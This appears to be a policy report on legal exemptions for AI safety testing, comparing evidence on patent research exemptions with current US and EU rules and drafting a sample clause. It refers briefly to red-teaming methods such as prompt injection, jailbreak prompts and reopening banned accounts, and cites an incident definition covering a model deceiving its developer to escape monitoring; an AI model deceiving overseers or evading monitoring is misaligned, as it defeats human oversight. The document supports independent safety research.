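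Celera protected these genes by contract. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence to turn it into a product. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured later research and diagnostic testing for each gene. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

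That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, so those left to Celera were less promising. Williams therefore compared each gene before and after it became free, and found that publications rose in the first year of free access and stayed higher. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier research interest did not predict which genes had to wait the extra year, so without the delay, research on the two groups should have developed alike. Annual publications on the later group caught up, but for years afterwards scientists had linked fewer of its genes to a trait. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

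Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera began competing with it, so Celera's hope of selling the data may have sped up the sequencing of all the genes. Celera also applied for patents on many of the genes. Fear of those patents could account for part of the decline, although the patent office rejected most of the applications.

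The decline is more surprising because Celera gave academics free access to its data, which resembled a research exemption for non-commercial work. Williams's figures do not separate academic papers from company papers, so they cannot show how well this access worked, but it did not prevent a substantial overall loss of research. Perhaps academics avoided data they could not share with colleagues, or genes whose medical uses would need a licence.

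In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams asked whether gene patents had the same effect as Celera's contracts. They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the differences in leniency between patent examiners, which mean that similar applications can succeed or fail depending on who reads them. Neither method showed that patents had an important average effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

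One explanation for the difference is that a patent application publishes the gene's sequence, which a scientist can then use without the owner noticing, whereas Celera controlled the data itself. That fits the survey well, but the two studies also covered different genes and licensing terms. A few patents could also have seriously harmed research even though the average effect was near zero.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

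Patents and contracts are harder to separate in the case of DuPont's mice. In the 1990s the chemical company controlled patents on two technologies for engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let a researcher switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont demanded costly licences, annual reports on the research and rights over what came out of it.

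In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop most of these terms for academics. After that, a scientist only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). The agreements did not cover mice made by other methods, such as the common knock-out technique, so those mice could serve as a comparison group.

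In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new mouse. About a tenth of the papers described Cre-lox or Onco mice. After the agreements, citations to these papers rose relative to the others, by 20 to 40% in an earlier draft that Williams cites. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not used that mouse before. The citing papers also had more keywords that were new for that mouse, which suggests that scientists were trying it on new problems.

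A laboratory that already had a licence could continue its line of research under the old terms. Those terms mainly deterred newcomers with untested ideas, who would have had to pay before knowing whether the ideas were any good. Murray and colleagues reported in the 2016 version of the paper that scientists did not create fewer new mice of these types in response to the cheaper terms, so the loss of control did not visibly reduce invention. But academics had created many of these mice, and they had reasons other than licensing income to continue.

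The agreements removed royalties and DuPont's claims on later discoveries, and at the same time made the mice available through the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier. Differences between the two technologies hint at which change mattered. Citations to Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to obtain, rose most clearly in basic research journals. Citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice but needed a separate licence as their work moved towards applications, so the increase is difficult to explain by easier access to the mice alone.

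### Evidence that patents also matter

Evidence from the Onco mice and from several studies of people who cannot easily ignore a patent suggests that patents, as well as refusals, can do damage.

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses 1,357 Federal Circuit rulings on patent validity, issued between 1983 and 2008, to study what happened after the court invalidated a patent. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because owners spend more on defending valuable patents and other inventors are also keener to build on them. But a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and the judges differ widely. One voted to invalidate in 24% of cases and another in 76%. A patent assigned to judges who often vote to invalidate was therefore more likely to be invalidated for reasons unrelated to its value.

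Invalidating a patent increased citations to it from other owners' later patents by about 50% over the next five years. The increase began only after two years, so publicity from the case probably did not cause it. The ruling also did not change the duty to cite, because applicants must cite a relevant earlier patent even after a court has invalidated it.

The effect of invalidating a patent varied widely, and for most patents Galasso and Schankerman detected none. They found an effect in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a category that includes biotechnology), but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The whole effect came from more small firms building on patents owned by large firms.

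These patents were unusually valuable, since owners rarely take a minor one to the Federal Circuit. Citations in later patents also measure only the work of people who file patents, which a university biologist studying a protein may never do. The result therefore concerns companies that check for patents because they expect to be sued, and it does not contradict the survey of academics.

Patents can deter research or testing that is also a visible business. For *Effects of Patents and Licenses on the Provision of Clinical Genetic Testing Services* (2003), Mildred Cho and colleagues surveyed 122 directors of American laboratories that offered genetic tests. They found that 25% had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and 53% said they had decided not to develop one. Clinical laboratories advertise their tests and charge for them, so patent owners can find them and lose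 sales to them.

Patents may also cause some of the trouble with materials. Scientists interviewed for a later survey blamed delayed or refused requests on universities' transfer agreements. Administrators require these agreements partly to protect the university's own patents and partly to avoid lawsuits from other owners. If the scientists are right, a policy adopted to protect patents can slow every request, including those for unpatented materials. Comparing refusal rates for patented and unpatented materials, as Walsh and colleagues did when they found that patented materials were no more likely to be refused, would not detect that effect.

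The studies suggest that a right restricts research when its owner can find the people who use the invention or can withhold something they need. DuPont and Celera could withhold something researchers needed, and the owners of patented genetic tests could find the laboratories that sold the tests. But a patent owner could not find a biologist who used a gene's published sequence at her own bench, or withhold anything she needed.

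### How much the drug-testing exemption contributed

Generic drugs offer the clearest before-and-after change for any patent exemption. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1998) that generics' share of prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984, when Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, to 43% in 1996. For top-selling drugs, the average time between patent expiration and the first generic fell from more than three years to less than three months.

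The shorter gap is the best evidence that the exemption worked. A generic company has to make the drug, compare it with the original and wait for the FDA's review, which together take far longer than three months. Companies that entered the market so soon after the patent expired must have started this work while it was in force. Some could have run their tests in a country where the drug had no patent, but the exemption made that unnecessary.

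The exemption's effect on the number of generics is much harder to estimate, because the same Act also let generic companies avoid repeating the original clinical trials. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from a copy of a drug. If it had to spend $20 million repeating the trials, it would not enter the market, even if the exemption let it start them early. If it could file a short application for $1 million instead, it would enter with or without the exemption, but the exemption would bring the copy to market perhaps two years sooner. Because the exemption's effect depends on whether the shorter application is available, there is no single figure for its share of the change.

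Other changes pushed in the same direction. In the 1970s and early 1980s, states repealed laws that had stopped pharmacists from substituting a generic for the brand-name drug a doctor had prescribed, and insurers later began to encourage substitution. The Act also applied to the whole country at once, so no group of similar drugs remained under the old rules for comparison.

European data have the same problem. The EU directive that introduced a testing exemption in 2004 also changed the period during which generic companies could not rely on the original trial data, so comparing European generic entry before and after 2004 would measure the combined effect of both changes.

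### Comparing countries

Research exemptions vary enough between countries to allow a comparison in principle. Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, reviewed interviews with researchers in Germany, where the exemption is broad, alongside American interviews, the 2004 survey and a multinational survey of scientists. Such evidence can show whether scientists in each country complain about patents, but not how much of any difference comes from the exemption, because Germany and the United States also differ in how they fund research and how readily patent owners sue. And if American academics mostly ignore patents, they may behave much like German scientists who have a legal right to experiment.

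A change within one country would be more informative. In 2005 Belgium extended its exemption from research on a patented invention to include research that uses one, while the neighbouring Netherlands kept a narrow rule. An economist could compare how often Belgian and Dutch laboratories used patented research tools before and after that year. No such study appears to have been published, so the claim that broad exemptions produce more research rests on legal argument and on indirect evidence from patents that ended early or became cheaper to use.

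### What could carry over to trained models

Nobody appears to have run a comparable study on trained models, so any lesson for AI is an inference from studies of genes, mice and patent lawsuits. Some of those findings apply to AI better than others.

The most reassuring result, that academics could ignore patents without much trouble, probably applies least to closed models. It depended on patent owners not knowing what researchers did in their laboratories. A developer that hosts its own model can log every prompt, link it to an account and close the account the same day. This makes a red team that probes a closed model easier to detect than an academic biologist, and more like a clinical laboratory that advertises a patented test.

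Researchers who study open-weight models are in a position closer to the biologist's. Once they have downloaded the weights, they can run an ablation experiment on their own computers, and the developer will not know until they publish. Many would probably ignore a new exclusive right, as academics ignored gene patents. An exemption might then add little to academic work, though it could matter a great deal to commercial testing firms, which have lawyers and clients who ask about legal risk.

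The better comparison for closed weights is with materials that another laboratory refuses to share. An exemption from patent infringement would not have made laboratories share those materials. Competition was one of the main reasons they refused, and it is likely to be at least as strong among AI developers.

Celera's case suggests that free academic use may not be enough if researchers cannot share what they work on or if commercial users need a licence. An AI exemption should therefore let testers pass on altered weights and recorded activations to others who want to check a result. The case also suggests that a short restriction can do lasting harm. Scientists could still study a gene a year late because people still carried it. But if researchers have to wait a year for access to a model that its developer will replace within two, millions of people may already have used the model by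 the time anyone finds its faults, and the findings may be of little use for its successor.

The agreements on DuPont's mice are the most encouraging precedent for access, because a one-page form brought in new researchers with new questions. Safety research especially needs them, since a small group of approved testers may keep looking for the same faults. But DuPont risked less than an AI developer would. A mouse in a university laboratory could not replace DuPont's business, and DuPont had little reason to fear what scientists would discover about it. Someone who receives a model's weights could leak them, and a tester may publish findings that embarrass the developer. A standard form for AI would therefore need security conditions that the mouse form did not, and would have to stop the developer from choosing only friendly testers.

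Galasso and Schankerman's result is better evidence that exclusive rights in models would hold back small AI companies than that such rights would hold back safety testers. The effect they found was strongest where large computing and electronics firms owned the patents and small firms wanted to build on them, and AI has many small firms in that position. But they measured new patented inventions, and a safety test is not usually an attempt to invent anything.

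A legislature could make an AI exemption easier to evaluate than the patent exemptions. Walsh and colleagues could compare refused requests for materials with a study from the late 1990s, but they had to rely on scientists' memories of five years earlier to find out whether universities had begun sending more warnings about patents. Before an AI exemption takes effect, a regulator could spend a year recording how many researchers asked for access to a model, how many developers refused, and how many testers lost their accounts. If the exemption then covered some types of model a year before others, economists could compare the two groups.

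## Judging what current AI rules and proposals exempt

No American statute gives AI safety testers a general exemption from a developer's rights. Several measures deal with part of the problem: a House bill against model theft, the copyright rules on digital locks, developers' own promises not to sue, and laws that require safety information. To be useful to a tester, a measure has to limit the right the developer would sue under, cover what the tester does, and let someone other than the developer decide who qualifies. Most importantly, it has to work even when the developer objects, and few of these measures do.

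### A theft bill that relies on the owner's terms

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would let the US government punish foreign entities that extract abilities from closed American models. It would not create a property right or give developers new grounds to sue. But it is the most detailed attempt in Congress to distinguish illegitimate model copying from legitimate research, so a law that does create such a right could easily reuse its wording.

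Under the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, unauthorised extraction to build or improve another model is an attack only if the person gets around an access control, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks a term of service that specifically forbids using the model's outputs for that purpose.

Most red-teaming falls outside this definition, because a tester who sends attacks and counts the refusals is not developing another model. But some safety research does involve training one. Suppose a university laboratory in Toronto opens a paid account in its own name, collects 30,000 replies from an American model and trains a small classifier on them to flag deceptive answers. The developer's terms forbid customers to use replies to develop any other AI model. The laboratory could argue that its classifier has not acquired any of the original model's capabilities,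 but the laboratory has still broken the kind of term the bill describes in order to develop a model.

The laboratory's location would not protect it, because the bill applies to entities based in China, Russia and other designated countries and to any other foreign entity that carries out an extraction attack. Officials would probably leave a Canadian university alone, since the bill's stated concern is foreign adversaries, but they could still put it on a public list of attackers for up to five years and consider it for export restrictions.

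The bill does exempt model training that complies with the owner's terms, or that falls "within a permitted exception or the express authorization of the owner". Complying with the owner's terms and having express authorization both amount to the owner's consent. A "permitted exception" is more promising, but the bill doesn't define it. It could mean an exception that the law permits, in which case a later research exemption would automatically protect the Toronto laboratory. It could also mean an exception that the owner permits, since "of the owner" may apply to "permitted exception" as well as "express authorization". A drafter could settle this by writing "an exception permitted by law".

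In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado supports the bill but objects to its use of terms of service. She points out that these private contracts differ between companies, change often and prohibit plenty of harmless conduct. The Toronto experiment could therefore count as an attack on one company's model but be permitted on another's, or become an attack when a company changes its terms. She would instead require intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities. She also wants explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

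The narrower definition would help testers more than the safe harbour would. Under it, the Toronto laboratory would no longer need to persuade anyone that its research was legitimate, because it used its own name. A laboratory would still need the safe harbour if it opened accounts under false names to prevent the developer from recognising its tests and adjusting the model. Maldonado does not propose wording for the safe harbour, and the term "legitimate" leaves open who decides which research qualifies.

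She also warns that the government would probably rely on what AI companies tell it when listing attackers, so a developer could in effect accuse a researcher whose findings it disliked. She would require officials to publish a summary of the evidence for each name.

In April 2026 the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 to send an amended version of the bill to the full House, which had not voted on it by the end of the month. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed attaching it to a larger bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), puts the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, in charge of identifying attackers. It keeps the definition and the exclusion, including the undefined "permitted exception".

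### What the Copyright Office refused and what it allowed

Unlike the theft bill, section 1201's ban on bypassing technical locks comes with a procedure for granting exemptions over an owner's objection. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of work on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) explains that the test is whether the ban is harming lawful uses of those works, or is likely to in the next three years.

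In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI systems are trustworthy, including whether they give biased answers. The Office refused. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the harms the researchers described came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. For example, an exemption from section 1201 would not restore a red team's account after a company closed it.

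NTIA (2024), a Commerce Department agency that gives its views on each round, had written to Perlmutter a month earlier. According to Law360, the agency would have supported an AI exemption similar to the existing one for security research. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said they disagreed because NTIA looks more at policy, while the Office looks at what the statute lets it do. The Office took no position on whether the research was worthwhile. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Wilson as saying that it "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

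The Copyright Office's reasons for the refusal were useful to testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office accepted that several common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. These include prompt injection, jailbreak prompts (messages written to get past a model's safeguards) and opening a new account after losing the old one because of the research. A tester's lawyer could show a judge this analysis, which takes up several pages of the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

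Courts would not have to follow the Copyright Office's view, though, and OpenEvidence's 2025 suit against Pathway over prompt injection still included a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created section 1201. The Office's view also does not affect contract claims, so a tester who opens a second account after a ban may still be breaking the developer's terms.

The Office's reasoning fits hosted models better than models that run on a customer's own device. Suppose a phone maker stores a small language model on its handsets in an encrypted file. A researcher who wants to record the model's activations must first break the encryption, which is much closer to circumventing an access control than writing a clever prompt is. If the file contains a copyrighted work, section 1201 could be the real obstacle, and an exemption would remove it.

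That researcher might be able to use the exemption for good-faith security research, which the U.S. Copyright Office renewed in its 2024 rule. It lets people bypass a lock on a program to find or fix a security flaw, either on a device they lawfully acquired or on someone else's computer with its owner's or operator's permission. They must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make such devices or their users safer. The researcher owns the phone and so doesn't need the manufacturer's consent. But a test for flattery or racial bias is not obviously a search for a security flaw. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the exemption again depends on the developer's permission.

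An AI statute would do well to copy two features of this exemption: the researcher need not belong to a university, and whether the work qualifies depends partly on how the researcher uses the results. One drawback is that qualifying for the exemption is no defence under other laws, such as the federal hacking statute. The Librarian can grant exemptions only from section 1201, and cannot exempt people who supply tools for breaking locks. The phone researcher could therefore publish the findings but might not be able to give another laboratory the software needed to repeat the work.

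The current round offers AI testers little new. On 28 October 2026 the Copyright Office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten proposed classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names six: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two for video games. None of the six covers AI research, and the article does not identify the other four. The Office also intends to recommend renewing the security research exemption unchanged.

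The Office also intends to renew two exemptions for text and data mining. According to Gayed, it confirmed in reply to a publishers' association that these let researchers bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. They apply only to researchers at non-profit institutions and have other limits. No exemption has been written for academics who want to bypass the locks on a model to test whether it is safe, even though these two allow them to break the lock on an e-book to help train one.

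The three-year cycle is too slow for AI. Petitions for this round closed on 24 August 2026, and the resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. A laboratory that encountered a new kind of lock in September 2026 would ordinarily have to wait for the next round, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030, long after the model it wanted to test had gone out of use.

Exemptions in this system also never become secure. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of manufacturers' challenge to the exemption for repairing medical devices. Eight weeks later the Copyright Office declined to renew that exemption by its quick procedure, because manufacturers had submitted new evidence against it. They argued that the software for servicing a machine and the software that runs it are separate works with separate locks. Supporters now have to make their case again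 in three rounds of comments, the first due on 7 December 2026. An AI developer that changes its products every few months would have new evidence each time an exemption came up for renewal. A permanent statutory exemption, which the regulator could expand but not withdraw, would avoid this.

### Promises not to sue

A developer can also give testers permission in advance. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors set out the safe harbour that the open letter of March 2024 asked for. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the researcher's account for that research. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants to keep out people who only pretend to be researchers, or the developer could offer a fair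 appeal after a suspension.

Longpre and his co-authors compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. Several promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way to read other customers' data. These promises did not clearly cover someone who showed that a model gives dangerous advice. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its promise to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The survey is out of date, since most of these companies have changed their products and policies, but later proposals tried to close the gap it identified.

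In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, published standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues a researcher over authorised work, the company agrees to confirm that it gave permission.

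Such a promise can protect testers better than a narrow statutory exemption, and they don't have to wait for Congress to act. Claims for breach of contract and unauthorised access both depend on the absence of permission, so a clear advance waiver defeats both, while a statute has to override each separately.

However, the terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital adopts them for a chatbot it built on another company's closed model, a red team that makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose has the hospital's permission but perhaps not the developer's. The developer could still close the account the chatbot depends on. A company can also decline to adopt the terms or stop offering them, and the developers with the most to fear from testing have the strongest reason to do so.

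In early September 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing. In the same week, OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Google limited a specialised cybersecurity model to vetted users. A developer may have good security reasons to restrict access to a model that can break into computers. But under a voluntary arrangement, it can do so without explaining why, just when independent testing matters most.

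### Europe's code of practice

Leading companies now make their most developed promise to testers in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

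That chapter applies to the most capable models. Before release, both the signatory's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory has searched and found no suitable evaluators. After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, which show what someone could do with the model after removing the other safeguards.

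Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A company needs the evaluators' permission to use their tests as training data for its models, so it cannot quietly train one to pass them.

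These conditions are the best existing draft for part of an AI research exemption. They regulate conduct regardless of the evaluator's motives and give the developer a short, fixed period to repair a fault. They also cover account suspensions, a problem that has never arisen under patent exemptions.

The code has two weaknesses as protection for testers. First, the promise applies to evaluators the company has admitted under its own published criteria, so a doctoral student with an ordinary account cannot be sure of it. Second, the company makes the promise in a code overseen by the Commission, not in a contract with the evaluator. If a signatory sued an evaluator, the evaluator could complain to the Commission and cite the code in court, but it is uncertain whether a judge would dismiss the lawsuit for that reason.

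The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received are insufficient to show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's interface or by further technical means, including source code. It doesn't need the owner's consent, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Article 92 doesn't mention infringement, but a court would be unlikely to punish an expert for copying something that the Commission had lawfully obtained. However, only the Commission can start an evaluation, so researchers who suspect a fault have to persuade officials to look for it.

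### American laws that could support a regulatory exemption

An American exemption modelled on section 271(e)(1) would protect testers only if another law required someone to submit information about AI models. So far, such laws have come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise those assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours.

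California protects certain employees of developers who report dangers, but it gives outside testers no defence against a developer's claims. The emergency office must accept incident reports from members of the public, which could give a student without a filing duty a formal channel, but the definition of an incident makes that channel much less useful. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. This limit is sensible for an incident register, which would otherwise have to include every successful red-team exercise. However, a laboratory planning such an evaluation would not be planning a reportable incident, so it could not rely on this channel for an exemption.

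Illinois comes closest to the drug model. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Someone has to produce the information for an audit, so a judge could compare a disputed test with what the audit was meant to examine. Independent researchers would benefit only if the exemption also covered people who supply evidence to an auditor.

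A federal exemption that copied the phrase "a Federal law" from section 271(e)(1) would not cover testing done under any of the three state laws. Congress has not yet required developers of general-purpose models to file safety tests, so the exemption would protect almost nobody outside fields such as medical devices, where the FDA already reviews software. The states could not fix this, because a state cannot create an exemption from a federal right. Congress would have to write "federal or state law", and it could add foreign regulators so that developers could use the same test in California and the European Union.

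Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would provide a federal basis for a research exemption. It would require developers to give a government centre a model's weights 21 days before release and would set up a test-bed. Having the weights would solve the access problem for the government, which could run ablation and fine-tuning experiments that no customer account allows. Three weeks is enough time for a prepared team to run known attacks but not for much open-ended research, so the centre would need to keep the weights after release.

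Handing over weights differs from filing test results. Under such a duty, the developer supplies the information, and a university that attacks the same model in its own laboratory contributes nothing to that submission. For an exemption to cover the university, the law would also have to direct the centre to receive outside findings.

The test-bed could be more valuable to outsiders, because researchers could study the weights where they are held and a developer would have less reason to fear a leak. Its value depends on who controls admission. In 2024 Warner and Senator Thom Tillis proposed a test-bed at the National Security Agency, where academics and companies could study other firms' closed models in a secure environment, but only "with the consent of the vendors of the models". A developer could then keep out the researchers most likely to find something wrong. A better rule would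 let the centre admit qualified researchers and let the developer object only on security grounds, with the centre deciding whether the objection is sound.

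## Drafting the clause and trying it on cases

The House bill, the copyright rules and the developers' own promises all leave gaps in the protection of a tester whom the developer wants to stop. A legislature that creates an exclusive right in trained models would therefore have to write its own research exemption. Patent law offers more than one answer to most of the drafting questions.

### The choices in order

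1. The drafter first decides which rights to limit. The exemption should cover every claim the owner could bring over the test, and Article 27(k) of the Unified Patent Court Agreement is a precedent for coordinating several rights.

2. Next come the acts the exemption covers. Section 271(e)(1), reproduced in WIPO's *35 USC § 271(e)*, lists them one by one, while the European research clause just refers to "acts". A list gives researchers more certainty. A list of techniques such as ablation would soon be out of date, so broad verbs such as "copy" and "alter" are safer.

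3. The exemption can cover only research on a model, as the European formula does, or also research with it, as Belgian law does. Safety testers need only the first, provided the wording includes altered versions of the model. Adding "with" would let a company use a rival's model for any project it could call scientific.

4. The purpose test can require that the work be solely research (*Madey*), mainly research (*CoreValve*) or objectively related to a permitted aim (*Edwards v. Meril*). The objective test is the easiest to apply, because a court can read a test plan but has to guess at motives. Existing drafts mix the three. The clause in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), written for the copyright exemption that the Copyright Office refused, uses "solely" for the research and "primarily" for the use of its results. HackerOne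 uses both words to define security research in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, but only "primarily" in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

5. Commercial testers can be in, as in Germany, or largely out, as under the Dutch ruling in *ARS v. Organon*. They should be in, because paid firms do much of the testing and a fee reveals little about whether the work is an experiment.

6. The exemption can depend on a filing with a regulator, as section 271(e)(1) does, or ignore regulators, as the European research clause does. A filing gives the tester certainty, but most interpretability research never leads to one. The exemption should therefore accept either a filing or research on the model.

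7. Poland's Supreme Court left outside suppliers unprotected in *Polpharma*, while the Federal Circuit protected one in *Shire*. The text that EU negotiators agreed for the new medicines directive covers both suppliers and service providers, according to Wolters Kluwer. AI testers need the second word most, because they rent computing from cloud companies.

8. Routine checks after approval fall outside the American exemption under *Momenta v. Teva*. An AI exemption should include them, because developers keep changing their models after release.

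9. *AbTox* let a company reuse its test data for any purpose, while the WTO panel in *Canada – Pharmaceutical Patents* accepted testing on the basis that nobody would sell the end products. The stricter rule suits AI, because someone can train a competing model on recorded replies.

10. Under *Madey*, the experimenter has to prove the whole defence. An AI statute should split the burden, so that the owner has to prove any misuse of the results.

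11. The research can be free, as in Germany, or need a paid licence, as Switzerland requires for biotechnological research tools. Safety testing should be free of licence fees, since it produces no sales to share with the owner. The tester would still pay the ordinary price of an account or of computing time.

### A sample clause

The wording below is an illustration of these choices. It does not come from any statute or bill.

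> (1) A person with lawful access to a trained model is not liable to its owner, under any law or contract, for using that access to copy, run, query, inspect or alter the model, or to train other models on its outputs, as far as reasonably needed for:
>
> (a) research designed to produce findings about how that model, or an altered version of it, behaves or works; or
>
> (b) testing reasonably related to a safety submission under federal, state or foreign law, before or after release.
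>
> (2) Anyone who supplies copies, computing or labour for this work has the same protection, unless they should know the work is not exempt.
>
> (3) Anyone may publish or sell the findings and share what others need to check them. Subsection (1) does not protect any other use of the copies, outputs or activations, or of models trained on them.
>
> (4) Reasonable security conditions in a contract still apply.
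>
> (5) The tester must prove that subsection (1) applies, and the owner must prove any other use.

The main patent exemptions have no equivalent to the "lawful access" requirement, because anyone can make a patented invention from its published description. Under the clause, a researcher with an ordinary account or a downloaded open-weight model has lawful access, but one using a stolen password does not. The words "using that access" let a customer attack a model with prompts but not break into the developer's servers to copy the weights. The statute should add that an owner can't make access unlawful just by banning research in its terms.

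The clause uses the term "trained model" because a wider term drew objections in the 2024 copyright proposal, which covered computer programs on any device on which an AI system operates. Opponents said the proposal would reach disc players and televisions with AI features, and one said it covered "any computer under the sun". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register narrowed the proposal to programs that are components of generative AI systems before analysing it. A trained model includes the software needed to run it, so the narrower term still covers what a tester has to copy.

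The words "under any law or contract" cover terms of use. At the 2024 hearing, a lawyer for copyright owners argued that a copyright exemption would not help researchers who drop projects for fear of breaching a service's terms, because the Office cannot excuse a breach of contract. Congress can, but under the findings in H.R. 8283, the owner's terms determine which research is legitimate. The sample clause takes that decision away from the owner, as the EU's software directive does for decompiling.

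Overriding every contract would go too far. A developer that lets a university study closed weights on a secure server must be able to enforce a promise not to copy them elsewhere. Without subsection (4), the university could sign that promise and then ignore it, and developers would stop offering such access. Owners will be tempted to call other restrictions security conditions, so a court must be able to decide whether a condition is reasonable.

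The clause protects a tester only from the model's owner, not from other rights holders or from prosecutors.

The phrase "as far as reasonably needed" comes from the German limit on scale. It applies to each act separately, so a laboratory that needs 5,000 replies for its experiment cannot use the exemption to collect 5 million.

Paragraph (a) follows the European formula, but its test is what the research was "designed to produce", which a court can check against the test plan. A finding need not be new, so repeating a test to confirm that a model is still safe qualifies, although it might not be an experiment under *Monsanto*. The paragraph does not list the dangers a researcher may study. In one study in the Copyright Office's record, researchers tried their attacks on 13 forbidden subjects, including malicious software, fraud and health advice. The Register noted that the techniques did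 not vary meaningfully with the goal of the research. A list of dangers would therefore lead to legal disputes without helping a judge recognise research.

Paragraph (b) takes "reasonably related" from section 271(e)(1) but leaves out "solely". As in *Merck v. Integra*, it protects failed tests and results that are never included in a regulatory filing. It also covers testing done to meet foreign law, as Germany's drug-testing exemption does, because one test may be used for several regulators. Work needs to meet only one of the paragraphs to be exempt, as with the separate clauses for experiments and for drug testing in the EPO's *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*.

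That agreement also shows why paragraph (b) should not name a particular safety statute. The agreement's drug-testing clause refers to Article 10(6) of the EU's 2001 medicines directive, including later amendments, but the EU has now replaced that directive instead of amending it. Wolters Kluwer expects the wider exemption to apply in the court once the agreement refers to the new law. A general reference to federal, state or foreign law would not go out of date like this.

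Subsection (2) treats suppliers according to what they should know, so a firm that sells models without their safeguards has to ask its customers more questions than a cloud company does.

Subsection (3) lets testers charge for their findings, so it needs a definition of "sell" that excludes blackmail. HackerOne lists withholding findings until someone pays as an example of conduct that may not be in good faith. A firm may sell its report to a hospital but may not threaten to publish it unless the developer pays. HackerOne's statement protects only research that the tester reports to the company while the company's programme is active. The sample clause has no such condition, so it still protects a tester who finds nothing wrong and reports nothing.

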